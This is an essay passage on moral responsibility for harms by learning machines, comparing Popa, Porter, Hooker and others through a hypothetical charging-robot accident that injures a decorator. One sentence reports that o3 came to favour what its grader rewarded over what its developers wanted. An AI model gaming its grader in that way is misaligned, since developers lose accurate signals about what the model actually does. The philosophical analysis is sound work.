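In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa holds that a machine's goals depend on people's. Her main example is a program that monitors users' mental health. It may learn by itself which messages are warning signs and set its own sub-goals, but its designers gave it the goal of improving people's health. She grants such a program minimal agency, since it acts by itself in accordance with a norm, but not moral agency, because only more advanced agents pursue goals of their own.

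She uses this view to argue against the *responsibility gap*, the worry that nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does if its makers could neither foresee nor control it. In one case from that debate, a toy robot learns to run around a flat and injures a child. Investigators who look only at the robot's operations may find nobody to hold responsible. If they ask what the robot was for, they can see that it was entertaining the child, as intended, but that its designers had not made sure it would do so safely.

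Popa's view provides a standard for judging a machine, but it does not always explain what the machine does. A machine's purpose can differ from what it pursues, and only tests can reveal the difference. For example, o3 came to favour what its grader rewarded over what its developers wanted.

### An accident with the charging robot

An office manager puts a desk lamp beside a stepladder so that a decorator can work late. The charging robot passes by and stores the lamp's direction. When its charge later falls to 30%, it turns to face the stored direction, drives forward and hits the ladder. The decorator falls and breaks a wrist. The designers had marked the charger with an ordinary bright lamp because a flashing one would have cost more, and they had not fitted a bumper that stops the motor. The manual did not mention other lamps.

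Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, suggests tracing responsibility through delegation. The people who put a system to work and the people who designed and approved it share responsibility for the harm it causes, even if none of them foresaw it. They also deserve blame if they were negligent or if the purpose did not justify the risk.

Applied to this accident, the views divide the explanation in different ways.

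| View | Machine | Designers | Office manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zerilli | was looking for its charger and had false information | explain why it could not tell the lamps apart | supplied the misleading lamp |
| Hooker | has only a mechanical explanation, as it cannot give reasons | may have to pay, if that would encourage safer designs | acted for a reason, to give the decorator light |
| Sandis | turned because of its charge and its program | had reasons for which they chose a cheap lamp | had a reason for which she moved the desk lamp |
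| Popa | followed a fixed rule towards a goal that people had set | set the goal and neglected safety | may share responsibility for how she used the robot |
| Porter | bears no moral responsibility | are responsible for the design they approved | is responsible for putting the robot to work |

Hooker's entry for the designers reflects his view that choosing between the machine and its designer is a "nonproblem". Because the behaviour of both has causes, he would ask which incentives lead to better results. He points to strict liability in American law, under which manufacturers pay for defects even if they were careful.

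Many of these entries are compatible. In an example Popa borrows from the philosopher R. G. Collingwood, a highway engineer attributes a crash to the state of the road, a police officer attributes it to a reckless driver, and both are right. A flashing lamp on the charger, a bumper on the robot or a different place for the desk lamp could each have prevented the decorator's fall, so citing one as a cause does not rule out the others.

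The wording of the accident report still matters. "The robot mistook a desk lamp for its charger" is true on Millikan's theory of content and easy to understand, but it attributes the mistake to the robot and leaves out the people who could have prevented it. A report that listed only currents and program steps would be no better, because it would not identify any mistake. To see how to prevent another accident, an investigator needs to know both what the stored direction was for and how the sensor works.

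Suppose the manual had warned customers in large print to keep other bright lamps away from the robot, and the manager had read the warning. The robot's circuits, program and path to the ladder would be the same, but she would bear much more of the responsibility.
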